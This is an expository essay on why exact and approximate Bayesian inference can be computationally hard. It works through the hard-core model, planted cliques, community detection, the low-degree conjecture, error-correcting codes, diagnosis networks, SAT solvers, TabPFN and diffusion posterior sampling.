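The towns without guards must form an independent set, which means that no road joins two of them. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each independent set is proportional to $\lambda^k$, where $k$ is the number of towns in the set and

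$$\lambda = \frac{1-g}{g}$$

Physicists call this distribution the hard-core model. They use it to model gases whose particles take up space, so two particles can't occupy neighboring positions.

If no town has more than $D$ roads, the difficulty of approximate inference changes at

$$\lambda_c = \frac{(D-1)^{D-1}}{(D-2)^D}$$

In 2006 Dror Weitz published a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the total weight of the independent sets for every $\lambda$ below this threshold. Sly proved in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2010) that no fast approximation scheme exists just above the threshold unless NP = RP. Galanis, Ge and colleagues widened the range of this result in *Improved Inapproximability Results for Counting Independent Sets in the Hard-Core Model* (2011). A later theorem by Sly and Nike Sun, used in *Approximation via Correlation Decay when Strong Spatial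 Mixing Fails* (2015), shows that for every value above the threshold it is NP-hard to approximate the total even to within an exponential factor.

| Most roads at any town | $\lambda_c$ | Inference is easy if each town hires a guard with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 49% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 57% |

If the towns flip fair coins, $\lambda$ is 1, and an agent can approximate its posterior quickly on every map with at most five roads per town, but not on every map with six. Sly needed a computer-assisted proof for the six-road case.

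### How far influence reaches

The threshold marks the point where distant parts of the map begin to affect each other. A branching map shows why. Suppose one central town has two roads leading outward, each town they reach has two more, and so on. Let $R$ be the odds that a town has no guard, given only what lies farther out. A town can go without a guard only if both of its outer neighbors have one, so if those neighbors each have odds $R'$, then

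$$R = \frac{\lambda}{(1+R')^2}$$

Suppose the agent learns that all the towns a certain number of steps from the center lack guards. With $\lambda = 1$, the central town lacks a guard with probability 32.2% if those towns are ten steps away and 31.5% if they are eleven steps away. The information barely affects the probability, and it would have even less effect if the towns were farther away.

With $\lambda = 4.5$, the odds end up alternating between 2 and 1/2, because 4.5 / (1 + 1/2)² = 2 and 4.5 / (1 + 2)² = 1/2. The central town then lacks a guard with probability at least 67% if the ring is an even number of steps away and at most 33% if it is an odd number. These bounds hold even if the ring is a million steps away. The odds alternate this way only when $\lambda$ is above 4, the threshold for three roads per town.

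Weitz's algorithm unrolls a town's surroundings into a tree of this kind and cuts it off at a modest depth, which is safe when distant towns have little influence. Sly's proof relies on distant towns having substantial influence. It uses two-sided random maps where the towns without guards gather mostly on one side or the other. Each map works like a large yes/no switch, and roads between two switches make opposite settings more likely. The most probable settings of a network of switches then solve max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

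Long-range influence makes hardness possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. Inference on the branching map is easy for any $\lambda$, because the map is a tree. Sly gives another example, a model of magnets that favor the same direction. Markov chains that change one magnet at a time can take exponential time on this model, but Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found a different algorithm that is fast.

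The threshold also concerns the worst graph of each degree. *Rapid Mixing on Random Regular Graphs beyond Uniqueness* (2025) reports that physicists expect typical graphs to behave differently, because weaker forms of the decay in influence persist past the threshold. For large $D$, the threshold is about $e/D$, or 0.00027 when $D$ is 10,000. According to *A simple proof of rapid mixing on random regular graphs beyond uniqueness* (2026), a simple Markov chain is fast on random graphs up to some constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{D}$, and $1/\sqrt{D}$ is 0.01 for the same $D$. At the threshold, the same chain takes polynomial time even on the worst graphs. The worst-case threshold is therefore far too low for random graphs of high degree.

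### A clique among a million people

Suppose that for every pair among a million people, a separate fair coin flip decides whether the two know each other. Then somebody picks 40 of the people at random and introduces them all to one another. The task is to find these 40 from the list of who knows whom. Theorists call this the planted clique problem, where a clique is a group whose members all know each other.

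The list contains enough information to identify the group. Forty people form 780 pairs, so a given group of 40 is a clique by chance with probability $2^{-780}$. There are about $2^{638}$ such groups, so the expected number of accidental cliques is about $2^{-142}$. The posterior therefore puts almost all its probability on the true group. In general, for large networks of $n$ people, the clique becomes identifiable once it is slightly larger than $2\log_2 n$, which is about 40 when $n$ is one million.

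An exhaustive search would have to check about $10^{192}$ groups of 40. The simplest fast method counts how many people each person knows, which is typically 500,000, give or take 500. Belonging to a clique of $k$ people adds about $k/2$ to a person's count, or only 20 for a clique of 40. The clique would need around 9,000 members for all of them to have higher counts than everyone else.

Better methods use the pattern of acquaintances as well as their number. In this example, the leading eigenvalue of the network's matrix reveals a clique of about $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000 people. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, put the record for nearly linear-time methods at $0.61\sqrt{n}$, which Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari reached in 2015 with a message-passing algorithm. Their own methods find smaller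 cliques but take longer. Here is what their running times would mean for a million people at a billion steps a second, ignoring constant factors:

| Clique size | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | $n^2$ | 17 minutes |
| 332 | $n^{2.37}$ | 2 days |
| 215 | $n^{2.79}$ | 2 years |
| 152 | $n^{3.25}$ | 1,000 years |
| 76 | $n^{4.20}$ | 500 million years |

(The theorems concern very large $n$, so the figures for a million are rough.)

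Finding the smallest cliques in the table requires guessing a few members. If the guesses are right, the rest of the clique is among the people who know all of them. Each correct guess halves the crowd but removes only one person from the clique, so the clique becomes easier to detect. However, nearly all guesses are wrong, and the number of attempts grows quickly.

Each row of the table is a polynomial-time method, since for any fixed fraction of $\sqrt{n}$, the running time is at most some power of $n$. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method works for cliques that grow more slowly, such as $n^{0.49}$. If they are right, planted clique has a statistical–computational gap, meaning that the data determine the answer but no fast algorithm finds it. If a coin flip decided whether to plant a clique of 100, an agent limited to fast methods would stay close to its prior of one half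 and have an excess log loss of nearly 1 bit.

### Hidden communities

Some hidden structures produce no such gap. Community detection is the task of recovering groups from a network in which people in the same group are more likely, or less likely, to know each other than people in different groups. The standard model, the stochastic block model, has one probability that two people know each other if they are in the same group and another if they are not.

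Suppose a large network has two equal groups, and an average person knows $i$ people inside the group and $o$ outside it. A fast algorithm can then divide people better than chance if

$$(i-o)^2 > i+o$$

If people have 8 acquaintances inside their group and 4 outside it, the square of the difference is 16 and the sum is 12. The square is larger, so the groups are detectable. With 7 and 5, the square is only 4 and the sum is still 12, so no algorithm, however slow, can do better than guessing. In this case the problem goes straight from easy to impossible, with no range where it is solvable but hard.

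When there are many groups, fast methods need more acquaintances per person to detect them than an exhaustive search does. Suppose there are 100 groups, everyone knows the same number of people, and nobody knows anyone in their own group. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) puts the threshold for fast detection at the square of the number of groups, or 10,000 acquaintances per person. An exhaustive search could detect the groups from about 900. Proving that a purely random network has no such division is harder still, and known fast methods need four times as many acquaintances as fast detection does, or 40,000 per person.

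These examples suggest that hard problems lie in a middle range of signal strength. An agent that can collect more data may be able to leave that range without a better algorithm.

### Why researchers believe in the gaps

A proof that planted clique is hard would also prove P ≠ NP, so for now the evidence is indirect. Much of it concerns low-degree polynomials. One example is a test in which each pair of people gets a score of +1 if they know each other and −1 if they don't. The test multiplies the three scores within each trio, then adds up the products over all trios.

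Without a planted clique, the products are as likely to be −1 as +1, and the total for a million people is typically within about $4 \times 10^8$ of zero. A clique of $k$ people adds about $k^3/6$. For $k = 40$ that is about 10,000, which is too small to detect. For $k = 1{,}000$ it is $1.7 \times 10^8$, still within the noise, and for $k = 2{,}000$ it is $1.3 \times 10^9$, which is large enough to detect.

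The total is a polynomial of degree 3 in the scores. The same calculation with patterns of $v$ people instead of trios gives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to $(k/\sqrt{n})^v$. Larger patterns don't help when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$, but adding up very many patterns does help when $k$ is only slightly below it, and this is how Kunisky and Mao reach 332. They use patterns of low treewidth because an algorithm can count those quickly.

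To apply this idea generally, theorists compare data that contain a signal, with distribution $P$, to pure noise, with distribution $Q$. They calculate the low-degree advantage, which is the best ratio of signal to noise that any polynomial $f$ up to some degree can achieve:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \max_f \frac{|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}}$$

If the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above $\log n$, they predict that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the signal. They use this degree because raising a matrix to a power of about $\log n$ is usually enough for its largest eigenvalue to dominate, so polynomials of that degree can imitate most methods that rely on eigenvalues. Wein lists several dozen problems, including planted clique and community detection, where the prediction agrees with the best known algorithms.

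Researchers have also proved that some families of algorithms, including a standard Markov chain and a broad class of convex relaxations, fail on cliques much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. They have reduced planted clique to other problems, such as finding a few variables that vary together in noisy data, so those problems are hard if planted clique is.

The failure of one family of algorithms doesn't always mean that a problem is hard, though. A geometric argument about local search, which improves a candidate group one member at a time, puts the threshold for planted clique near $n^{2/3}$. For a million people that is 10,000, more than ten times the clique size that faster methods can handle. Wein reports that the predicted threshold falls to about $\sqrt{n}$ if the search works with groups much larger than the clique. Deshpande and Montanari wondered whether their $0.61\sqrt{n}$ was a fundamental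 limit for algorithms that run in nearly linear time. Kunisky and Mao's method shows that it isn't, if matrix multiplication can be as fast as many theorists suspect.

### Where predicted hardness failed

Low-degree polynomials sometimes fail on problems that another fast algorithm solves. One example is the odd-or-even puzzle from the section on structure, in which an agent learns the parity of many groups of three hidden coins. With 10,000 coins, the agent can use Gaussian elimination to distinguish parities of real coins from random reports once it has somewhat more than 10,000 reports. The low-degree method predicts that about a million reports ($n^{3/2}$ for $n$ coins) are necessary.

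Lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, can also solve some problems that low-degree polynomials cannot. Suppose a list of 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, lies hidden in a random $d$-dimensional subspace. Low-degree polynomials can find it only if $d$ is well below 100, while lattice reduction works for $d$ up to 9,999.

Both methods need nearly perfect data, and a small share of wrong reports makes Gaussian elimination fail. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins therefore conjectured only that, if the low-degree advantage is bounded, no fast algorithm can detect the signal after random noise has replaced a small constant fraction of the data. The conjecture also requires that the noise distribution treat every entry independently and that the signal not depend on how the vertices are numbered.

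Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, refuted one version of the conjecture by exploiting its definition of noise, and suggested a repair. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then refuted the version that predicts longer than polynomial running times. Their counterexample uses graphs that encode the values of a secret polynomial, most of them corrupted. A decoding method for error-correcting codes recovers the polynomial in about $n^{\log n}$ steps, far fewer than the conjecture allowed. This left open whether the conjecture held for polynomial-time algorithms.

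Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, settled that too. Mao's graphs match pure noise exactly on every small set of edges, so their low-degree advantage is zero. The test that detects them works as follows:

1. Choose a small number of reference vertices, proportional to $\log n$, and about $\sqrt{n}$ others.
2. For each of the others, write down a column of zeros and ones for its links to the reference vertices.
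3. Lengthen the column with the products of its entries, up to a certain number at a time.
4. Check whether some of the columns add up to zero modulo 2.

In a random graph they almost never do, but in Mao's graphs some must, because an algebraic rule confines the columns to a small space. The test tolerates noise because enough columns are unaffected. If there are 60 reference vertices and noise replaces 1% of the links, more than half the columns remain intact. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

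The graphs built by Mao and by Buhai and colleagues hide their signal in error-correcting codes. It would be surprising to find such codes in a social network or a patient's blood tests, so these results give little reason to doubt the predictions for ordinary noisy data. They do weaken the general argument that if low-degree polynomials can't detect a signal, no fast method can. Wein points out that planted clique doesn't meet Hopkins's noise condition, because replacing even a small share of links breaks up the clique. The best evidence for its hardness is still that many people have looked for a better algorithm without finding one. AI models are now part of that search, since Mao used ChatGPT models to help develop the proofs and GPT-6 to speed up the test.

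### Message passing on networks with loops

Approximate inference has had its strongest practical success in error correction. A phone receives a string of bits, some of them wrong, and must compute the posterior probability of each original bit. The sender has added check bits that record whether certain groups of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Elwyn Berlekamp, Robert McEliece and Henk van Tilborg proved in 1978 that finding the most probable message is NP-hard for arbitrary codes of this type.

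Phones and Wi-Fi equipment routinely decode such messages with loopy message passing. On a tree, message passing is a form of variable elimination. Each link carries a summary of all the evidence on one side of it, and combining the summaries gives exact posteriors in linear time. On a network with loops, the same rule can count evidence more than once, because its effect travels around a loop and returns as if it were new.

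In codes with few bits in each check, most loops are long, so a message usually has little effect when it returns to its starting point. In 2001, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed codes for which message passing, in theory, comes within 0.0045 decibels of the best performance any decoder could achieve. These codes show that inference can be easy in large networks with many loops. But engineers choose them because message passing works on them, so their success is little evidence about how hard inference is in networks that nobody designed.

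Results on other networks are mixed. In 1999 Kevin Murphy, Yair Weiss and Michael Jordan compared loopy message passing with exact posteriors on several networks. When the procedure converged, its answers were usually good approximations. On a large medical network, it oscillated between values that had no clear relation to the correct ones.

### Diagnosis

That medical network, QMR-DT, links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, meaning symptoms and test results. Kozlov and Singh (1996) explain what makes such networks difficult in *Computational complexity reduction for BN2O networks using similarity of states*. The diseases are independent before any findings are observed, and each disease a patient has can independently cause a finding. Suppose flu causes a fever with probability 60%, tonsillitis with probability 50%, and other causes with probability 10%. A patient with both diseases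 avoids fever with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18.

An absent finding is easy to take into account. If the patient has no fever, we multiply the odds of flu by 0.4 and the odds of tonsillitis by 0.5, and the diseases stay independent. A present finding makes the diseases dependent. If the patient has a fever, learning that they have flu makes tonsillitis less likely, because flu already explains the fever. The probability of a present finding is 1 minus a product. With $m$ present findings, we have to multiply $m$ such differences, which expand into $2^m$ terms.

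With 600 diseases and one step per disease for each term, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need less than a second for 20 present findings, about a week for 40, and about 22,000 years for 60. So inference on the same network can be easy for one patient and infeasible for another, at least with this method. Kozlov and Singh report that users of QMR-DT had to turn to heuristic search or random simulation, which sometimes failed to give a satisfactory error bound in time. On smaller networks of this type, their approximation, which groups similar disease combinations together, had a maximum error as low as 5% in a tenth of the computing time.

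An intensive-care network gave more encouraging results. Chavez and Cooper (1989), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Randomized Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference*, tested a Markov chain method on DxNet, a network for interpreting alarms. Their worst-case formula required 1,332 samples of about 257 billion steps each to guarantee errors below 0.1. In practice, the chain came close to the right distribution after "many thousands" of steps per sample, millions of times fewer than the formula required. They could check this because an exact algorithm also solved the network.

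A worst-case bound may thus greatly overstate the difficulty of inference in a particular network. But exact inference was also easy on DxNet, so the DxNet results don't show how well sampling works on networks where exact inference fails.

### Satisfiability solvers

The most systematic record of difficulty in practice is for satisfiability, the problem used to prove Cooper's theorem. Companies routinely use satisfiability solvers to check chip designs and software, on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. Counting a formula's solutions is harder than finding one, but the solver-based approximate counters that Chakraborty and colleagues described also handle very large formulas.

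The same programs can fail on much smaller random formulas. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest for their size at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where they change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Near that ratio, an unsatisfiable formula with fewer than a thousand variables can be too hard for the programs to solve in practice. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi partly explained this in 1988 by proving that random unsatisfiable formulas almost always require exponentially long proofs in resolution, the style of reasoning that most modern solvers use.

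Industrial formulas often have structure that random ones lack. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described a logistics problem with about 6,800 variables in which setting the right twelve made the rest easy to solve, and twelve true-or-false variables have only 4,096 possible combinations of values.

The annual SAT Competition gives a rough idea of what solvers can handle. Its main track allows 5,000 seconds per formula, and in recent years the best solvers have finished roughly two thirds to three quarters of about 400 formulas. These results don't show the success rate in everyday use, because the organizers leave out many easy formulas that wouldn't help distinguish good solvers from poor ones.

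### Who chooses the problems

Selection biases nearly all this evidence, sometimes toward easy problems and sometimes toward hard ones. Engineers pick codes they can decode. People who build diagnosis networks pick forms that keep the calculations manageable, and they are more likely to publish a model that works than one that never finished running. Theorists, however, have an incentive to study hard problems. Wein remarks that planted clique became popular mainly for its connections to other problems, while sparse principal component analysis seems closer to real data. Published medical cases also tend to be unusually difficult, since routine ones are not worth an article.

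Any survey of applications is also biased towards easy problems, because some hard ones would go unrecognized. To anyone limited to fast methods, a network with a planted clique of 100 looks like an ordinary random network. They would conclude that the data contain no pattern and attribute their uncertainty to missing information, not to an inference problem they had failed to solve. Hard problems of this type could be common without anyone noticing. The success of inference in medicine or engineering shows that many useful problems are easy, but the unexplained variation in the same data may not be random.

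Researchers can measure part of the excess log loss when they can draw samples from a model. They generate a hidden cause together with its evidence, give only the evidence to two inference algorithms, and score both against the true cause. The posterior, even if it is unknown, sets the same minimum expected loss for both algorithms, so the difference between their average losses is the difference between their excess losses. If one algorithm averages 0.9 bits per question and the other 0.4, the first has an excess of at least 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.4 bits could be due to missing information, insufficient computation, or both, and only a better algorithm or an exact answer could distinguish these causes.

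## Can trained neural networks do better than designed algorithms?

Researchers can also train an inference algorithm on the simulated cases they use to score such algorithms. A program generates hidden causes together with their evidence, and training adjusts a neural network until it assigns high probabilities to the true causes. In this approach, called amortized inference, the training may take months, but the network then answers each query with one quick computation. Networks trained in this way now predict better than most conventional methods on ordinary tables of data, but they fail on problems where theorists expect every fast algorithm to fail.

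### Training as advice

A trained network is a fixed set of numbers and a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, which complexity theorists call a circuit. The numbers may store the results of a very long computation, so the network could in principle answer queries that no fast program could answer from scratch.

The class P/poly describes this possibility. A problem is in P/poly if, for every input size $n$, some circuit of polynomial size answers all inputs of that size correctly. The definition doesn't require a method for finding the circuits. Equivalently, a problem is in P/poly if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it when given a polynomial-length string of "advice" that depends only on the input size. Kosoy's existence theorem for optimal estimators used this kind of advice.

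Advice can make it possible to solve problems that no algorithm can solve alone. Suppose the question is whether program number $n$ ever stops, and the input is a row of $n$ ones. No algorithm can answer this for every $n$, but there is only one input of each size, so one bit of advice per size is enough. We therefore can't dismiss trained networks just because NP-complete problems probably have no fast algorithms.

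Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave a better reason for doubt in 1980, when they proved that if NP-complete problems had polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. That level includes statements of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ that makes $\varphi(x, y)$ true". If a small circuit solves satisfiability, we can use it to find $y$ by fixing the variables of $y$ one at a time. The statement is then true exactly when there is a small circuit that, for every $x$, outputs a $y$ that makes $\varphi(x, y)$ true. A faulty circuit can't make a false statement look true, because each $y$ is quick to check. The reworded statement puts "there is" before "for every", and repeating this swap shortens any longer chain of such phrases to two.

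If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, as most theorists think, then no family of polynomial-size networks can keep its excess log loss below 1 bit on every yes/no query, regardless of training time. Such networks could be used to solve 3-SAT, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

The training has to be feasible too. If it takes polynomial time, then training and answering together are a randomized polynomial-time algorithm, and the earlier theorems apply to the combination. Preparation that takes longer than polynomial time can help, but only to a limited extent. In 1980 Martin Hellman described an attack on ciphers that goes through all $N$ keys once, in advance, and stores a table of about $N^{2/3}$ entries. After that, it can find most keys in about $N^{2/3}$ steps each. For a 128-bit key, each search is about seven trillion times faster than trying every key, but it still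 requires about $5 \times 10^{25}$ steps and a table with as many entries.

Memorizing answers doesn't work either. There are about $10^{1670}$ different 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 427 clauses, so almost every query will be new.

Training offers good average accuracy on queries like those in the training data. On the QMR-DT diagnosis network, the standard exact method would take about 22,000 years for a patient with 60 findings. But suppose nearly all of a hospital's patients have one of a few hundred combinations of diseases. A network trained on simulated patients from that hospital could learn these combinations without anyone describing them. Its accuracy would not be guaranteed for an unusual patient.

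### How training leads to the posterior

A prior-data fitted network, a type that Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), learns from made-up data sets. Its training repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior, such as a rule that links blood tests to a disease.
2. Use the hypothesis to generate a data set, and hide one of the labels.
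3. Give the network the rest of the data set and have it assign probabilities to the hidden label.
4. Adjust the network slightly to reduce its log loss on the true label.

Let $D$ be everything the network sees and $q$ its belief about the hidden label $y$. By the same algebra as in the first section, its average loss over the simulated data sets is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(p(y \mid D))\big] + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid D)\,\|\,q(y \mid D)\big)\big]$$

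where $H$ is the entropy, the loss that would remain with the exact answer. The network can't change the first term. The second is its average excess log loss, so training that lowers the total must lower the excess. The excess reaches zero only when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution, which is the probability of each label after averaging over all hypotheses according to their posterior.

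For example, suppose each data set is a series of flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Among simulated data sets that begin with three heads, the fourth flip is heads 80% of the time. A network given three heads therefore has the lowest average loss if it outputs an 80% probability of heads, which is the correct Bayesian answer, even though nobody calculated a posterior to train it.

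The method works for any prior we can sample from. According to *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), the network stays fixed after training and makes predictions for a new data set in a fraction of a second. A Markov chain has to start again for each data set, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that the computation used to train a network can be spread over any number of later tasks.

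The derivation shows which answer has the lowest loss, but training might never reach it. If the simulated data are keystreams, the loss will stay near 1 bit per symbol. The excess is also an average, so a network with an average excess of 0.01 bits could be off by 10 bits on one data set in a thousand.

*Universal priors* (2026) compared a trained transformer, the type of network used in language models, with the exact Bayesian estimator for a prior simple enough that the estimator was easy to compute. The difference between them was small compared with the exact estimator's own regret, meaning its extra error from not knowing the true distribution. On data sets longer than those in training, the transformer's estimates fitted a modified posterior that raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$. Training can therefore closely approximate a posterior that is easy to compute, but the same test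 can't be run where the exact answer is infeasible to compute.

### Predictions from tables

The best-known prior-data fitted network is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the company that develops it, lists how large a table each release can handle:

| Release | Year | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
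| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The main benchmark, TabArena, has 51 data sets with up to 100,000 rows. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The usual methods for such data are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Software tunes them separately for each data set.

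*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that a single pass through the network beat these methods on data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that, across all 51 data sets, a version that spends extra computation on each query led every individual model from other developers by more than 200 points. It also led AutoGluon, a system that spent four hours tuning and combining many models, by more than 100 points and was ten times faster. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 led a newer version of AutoGluon by 130 points, which means winning about 68% of comparisons, and took a fifth of the time.

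All these figures come from the developer, Prior Labs, which also reports where the network still loses. BeyondArena, another benchmark, includes tests on data from a hospital or country that is missing from the training rows, or from a later period. On these tests and on very large tables, conventional neural networks tuned for each data set still do best. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them. This is roughly what we would expect of amortized inference, which is most accurate on data that resemble its simulations. Prior Labs improved the results partly by including more tables of the difficult kinds in the simulations.

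TabPFN's success is good evidence that amortized inference is useful, but weaker evidence about how hard posteriors are to compute. The benchmarks evaluate predictions on real data, for which nobody knows the exact posterior or even the right prior. Boosted trees aren't designed to compute TabPFN's posterior, so TabPFN may beat them because its prior suits the data better, not because it has overcome a computational obstacle.

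### Diffusion models: easy to sample, hard to condition

Image generators use another kind of trained network, the diffusion model. Training adds Gaussian noise to real images and has the network estimate the clean image $x$ from the noisy one, $\tilde x$. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the posterior average of the clean image. It also gives the "smoothed score", the direction in which the log density $\log p_\sigma$ of noisy images rises fastest:

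$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] - \tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the scores in small steps while it lowers $\sigma$.

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, call a distribution over $d$ coordinates well-modeled if a network of polynomial size can compute its smoothed scores accurately at every relevant noise level $\sigma$. The mean squared error can be at most $1/(d^C\sigma^2)$ for some constant $C$, and $\sigma$ ranges from $d^{-C}$ to $d^C$. Earlier theorems about diffusion guarantee that sampling from such a distribution takes only polynomial time, because small errors in the scores change the sampled distribution only slightly.

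Most applications need samples that also fit some measurements. A doctor with an incomplete MRI scan, for instance, wants images that are anatomically plausible and agree with the scan. Formally, the agent sees $m$ numbers

$$y = Ax + \text{noise}$$

for a known matrix $A$ and Gaussian noise of size $\beta$, and wants samples from the posterior of $x$ given $y$. The trained model supplies the prior, and the likelihood is a simple formula, so one might expect this to be fast as well. Gupta and colleagues proved that it isn't fast in general if one-way functions exist.

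The proof starts from pairs $(s, f(s))$, where $f$ is a one-way function. These pairs are easy to generate but hard to complete from $f(s)$ alone. However, they may not be well-modeled. At intermediate noise levels, many different pairs could have produced the same noisy point, and averaging over them might be hard. If so, the diffusion model couldn't generate the pairs.

Gupta and colleagues avoid this by hiding $f(s)$ in the fine detail of a bell curve. Each bit of $s$ becomes a coordinate near $+R$ or $-R$, for some large $R$. Each bit of $f(s)$ becomes a coordinate drawn from a standard bell curve restricted to evenly spaced values. With a spacing of 0.2, the allowed values are 0, ±0.2, ±0.4 and so on if the bit is +1, and ±0.1, ±0.3 and so on if it is −1. The bit determines the offset of the grid but doesn't change the overall shape of the curve.

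This makes the scores easy to compute at every noise level:

- When the noise is large compared with the spacing, the grids blur into smooth curves. With a spacing of 0.2 and noise of 0.2, the densities for the two phases differ by less than one part in ten million. The network can ignore $f(s)$ and treat all coordinates as independent.
- When the noise is small compared with $R$, the signs of the first coordinates reveal $s$. The network can then compute $f(s)$, which is the easy direction, and it knows which grid each remaining coordinate belongs to.

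The two ranges overlap, so they cover all noise levels. As the sampler lowers the noise, it settles on $s$ while $f(s)$ is still undetectable, then fills in $f(s)$.

Suppose an agent measures only the coordinates that encode $f(s)$. A reading of 0.31 with noise of 0.02 almost certainly comes from 0.3, so the bit is −1. The measurements therefore reveal $f(s)$, and the signs of a posterior sample's first coordinates must give an input that $f$ maps to $f(s)$. So anyone with a posterior sampler can invert $f$ by encoding the target in this way, running the sampler and reading the signs. Even a sampler that may be off by up to 1/10, and may fail a tenth of the time, would invert $f$ at least a quarter of the time.

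If one-way functions exist, posterior sampling takes superpolynomial time for some well-modeled distributions, with any number of measurements between $d^{0.01}$ and $d/2$. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way function on $m$ bits takes exponential time to invert, sampling takes at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ steps, which is exponential in the number of measurements.

A simple method nearly matches this bound. Rejection sampling generates an image $x$ from the diffusion model and keeps it with probability

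$$e^{-\|Ax - y\|^2/2\beta^2}$$

Gupta and colleagues show that for most measurements, rejection sampling takes about $(c/\beta)^m$ attempts, for some constant $c$. Ignoring the constant, noise of $\beta = 0.1$ and $m = 20$ measurements would require generating $10^{20}$ images. In the hard example, the exponent for rejection sampling is only about $\log\log d$ times the lower bound's, a factor below 5 for $d$ = one million coordinates, so no general method can be much faster.

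These bounds apply to every algorithm, including a network trained directly on pairs of images and measurements. (For networks whose training takes longer than polynomial time, we have to assume that $f$ also resists polynomial-size circuits, as cryptographers often do.)

### Where conditioning is feasible

Gupta and colleagues observe that people run approximate posterior samplers every day and seem to get decent results. They conclude that any theory of this success must make assumptions about the data, since their hard distribution isn't natural.

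*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) analyzes one such assumption, that the prior is strongly log-concave. This means its log density curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $\alpha$, so it has a single peak. A linear measurement with Gaussian noise can only add to this curvature, so the posterior is at least as strongly log-concave as the prior. Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards higher density, then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\alpha$ plus a term that depends on how far away it starts. To keep that starting distance small, the method moves through a series of measurements with less and less noise. The hard distribution is far from strongly log-concave, since it has a separate cluster for every possible $s$.

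*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) makes weaker assumptions about the prior but gives a weaker guarantee, based on Fisher divergence, which compares the scores of two distributions. Fisher divergence detects errors in the shape of each cluster but can miss errors in how probability is divided between distant clusters. That may be good enough for restoring a photograph, but not for a doctor who needs to know how probable a tumor is, because the answer may depend entirely on that division. The paper also notes that Joan Bruna and Jiequn Han used a physical model of interacting magnets to show that posterior sampling from diffusion models is hard in the worst case, assuming only that NP and RP differ. The hardness would therefore hold even if one-way functions did not exist.

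### Learned samplers against Markov chains

Even when the only goal is to generate samples, a diffusion model has to solve an inference problem at every noise level, which a designed algorithm may never have to do.

Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, compared the two approaches on spin glasses, physical models in which many variables interact with random strengths. At high temperature the variables are nearly independent, and sampling gets harder as the temperature falls. They also considered autoregressive networks, which generate variables one at a time, each given the previous ones, as language models do with words. For models with three-way interactions, these are the lowest temperatures at which each method should be fast:

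| Method | Continuous variables | Yes/no variables |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chains and Langevin dynamics | 0.612 | 0.682 |
| Diffusion | 0.667 | 0.741 |
| Autoregressive networks | 0.707 | 0.759 |

At a temperature of 0.65, for example, a Markov chain can sample the continuous model quickly, but a diffusion model can't. As the diffusion model removes noise, it passes through a range of noise levels where the best estimate of the clean variables changes abruptly, and known fast denoisers fail to find the new best estimate.

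On planted problems, by contrast, diffusion and autoregressive methods seem to tolerate more noise than Markov chains. Ghio and colleagues studied the recovery of a hidden vector, 8% of whose entries are nonzero, from a noisy matrix. The data determine the answer up to a noise level of about 1.03 in suitable units, but fast message-passing methods work only up to about 0.98, and no known fast method works between the two. Diffusion and autoregressive methods can sample the posterior up to about 0.98, while earlier work suggests that Markov chains work only at lower noise levels.

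These figures are theoretical predictions, based partly on non-rigorous methods from physics. They assume the best denoiser a fast algorithm could provide. A trained network could therefore do worse, but Ghio and colleagues don't expect it to do better.

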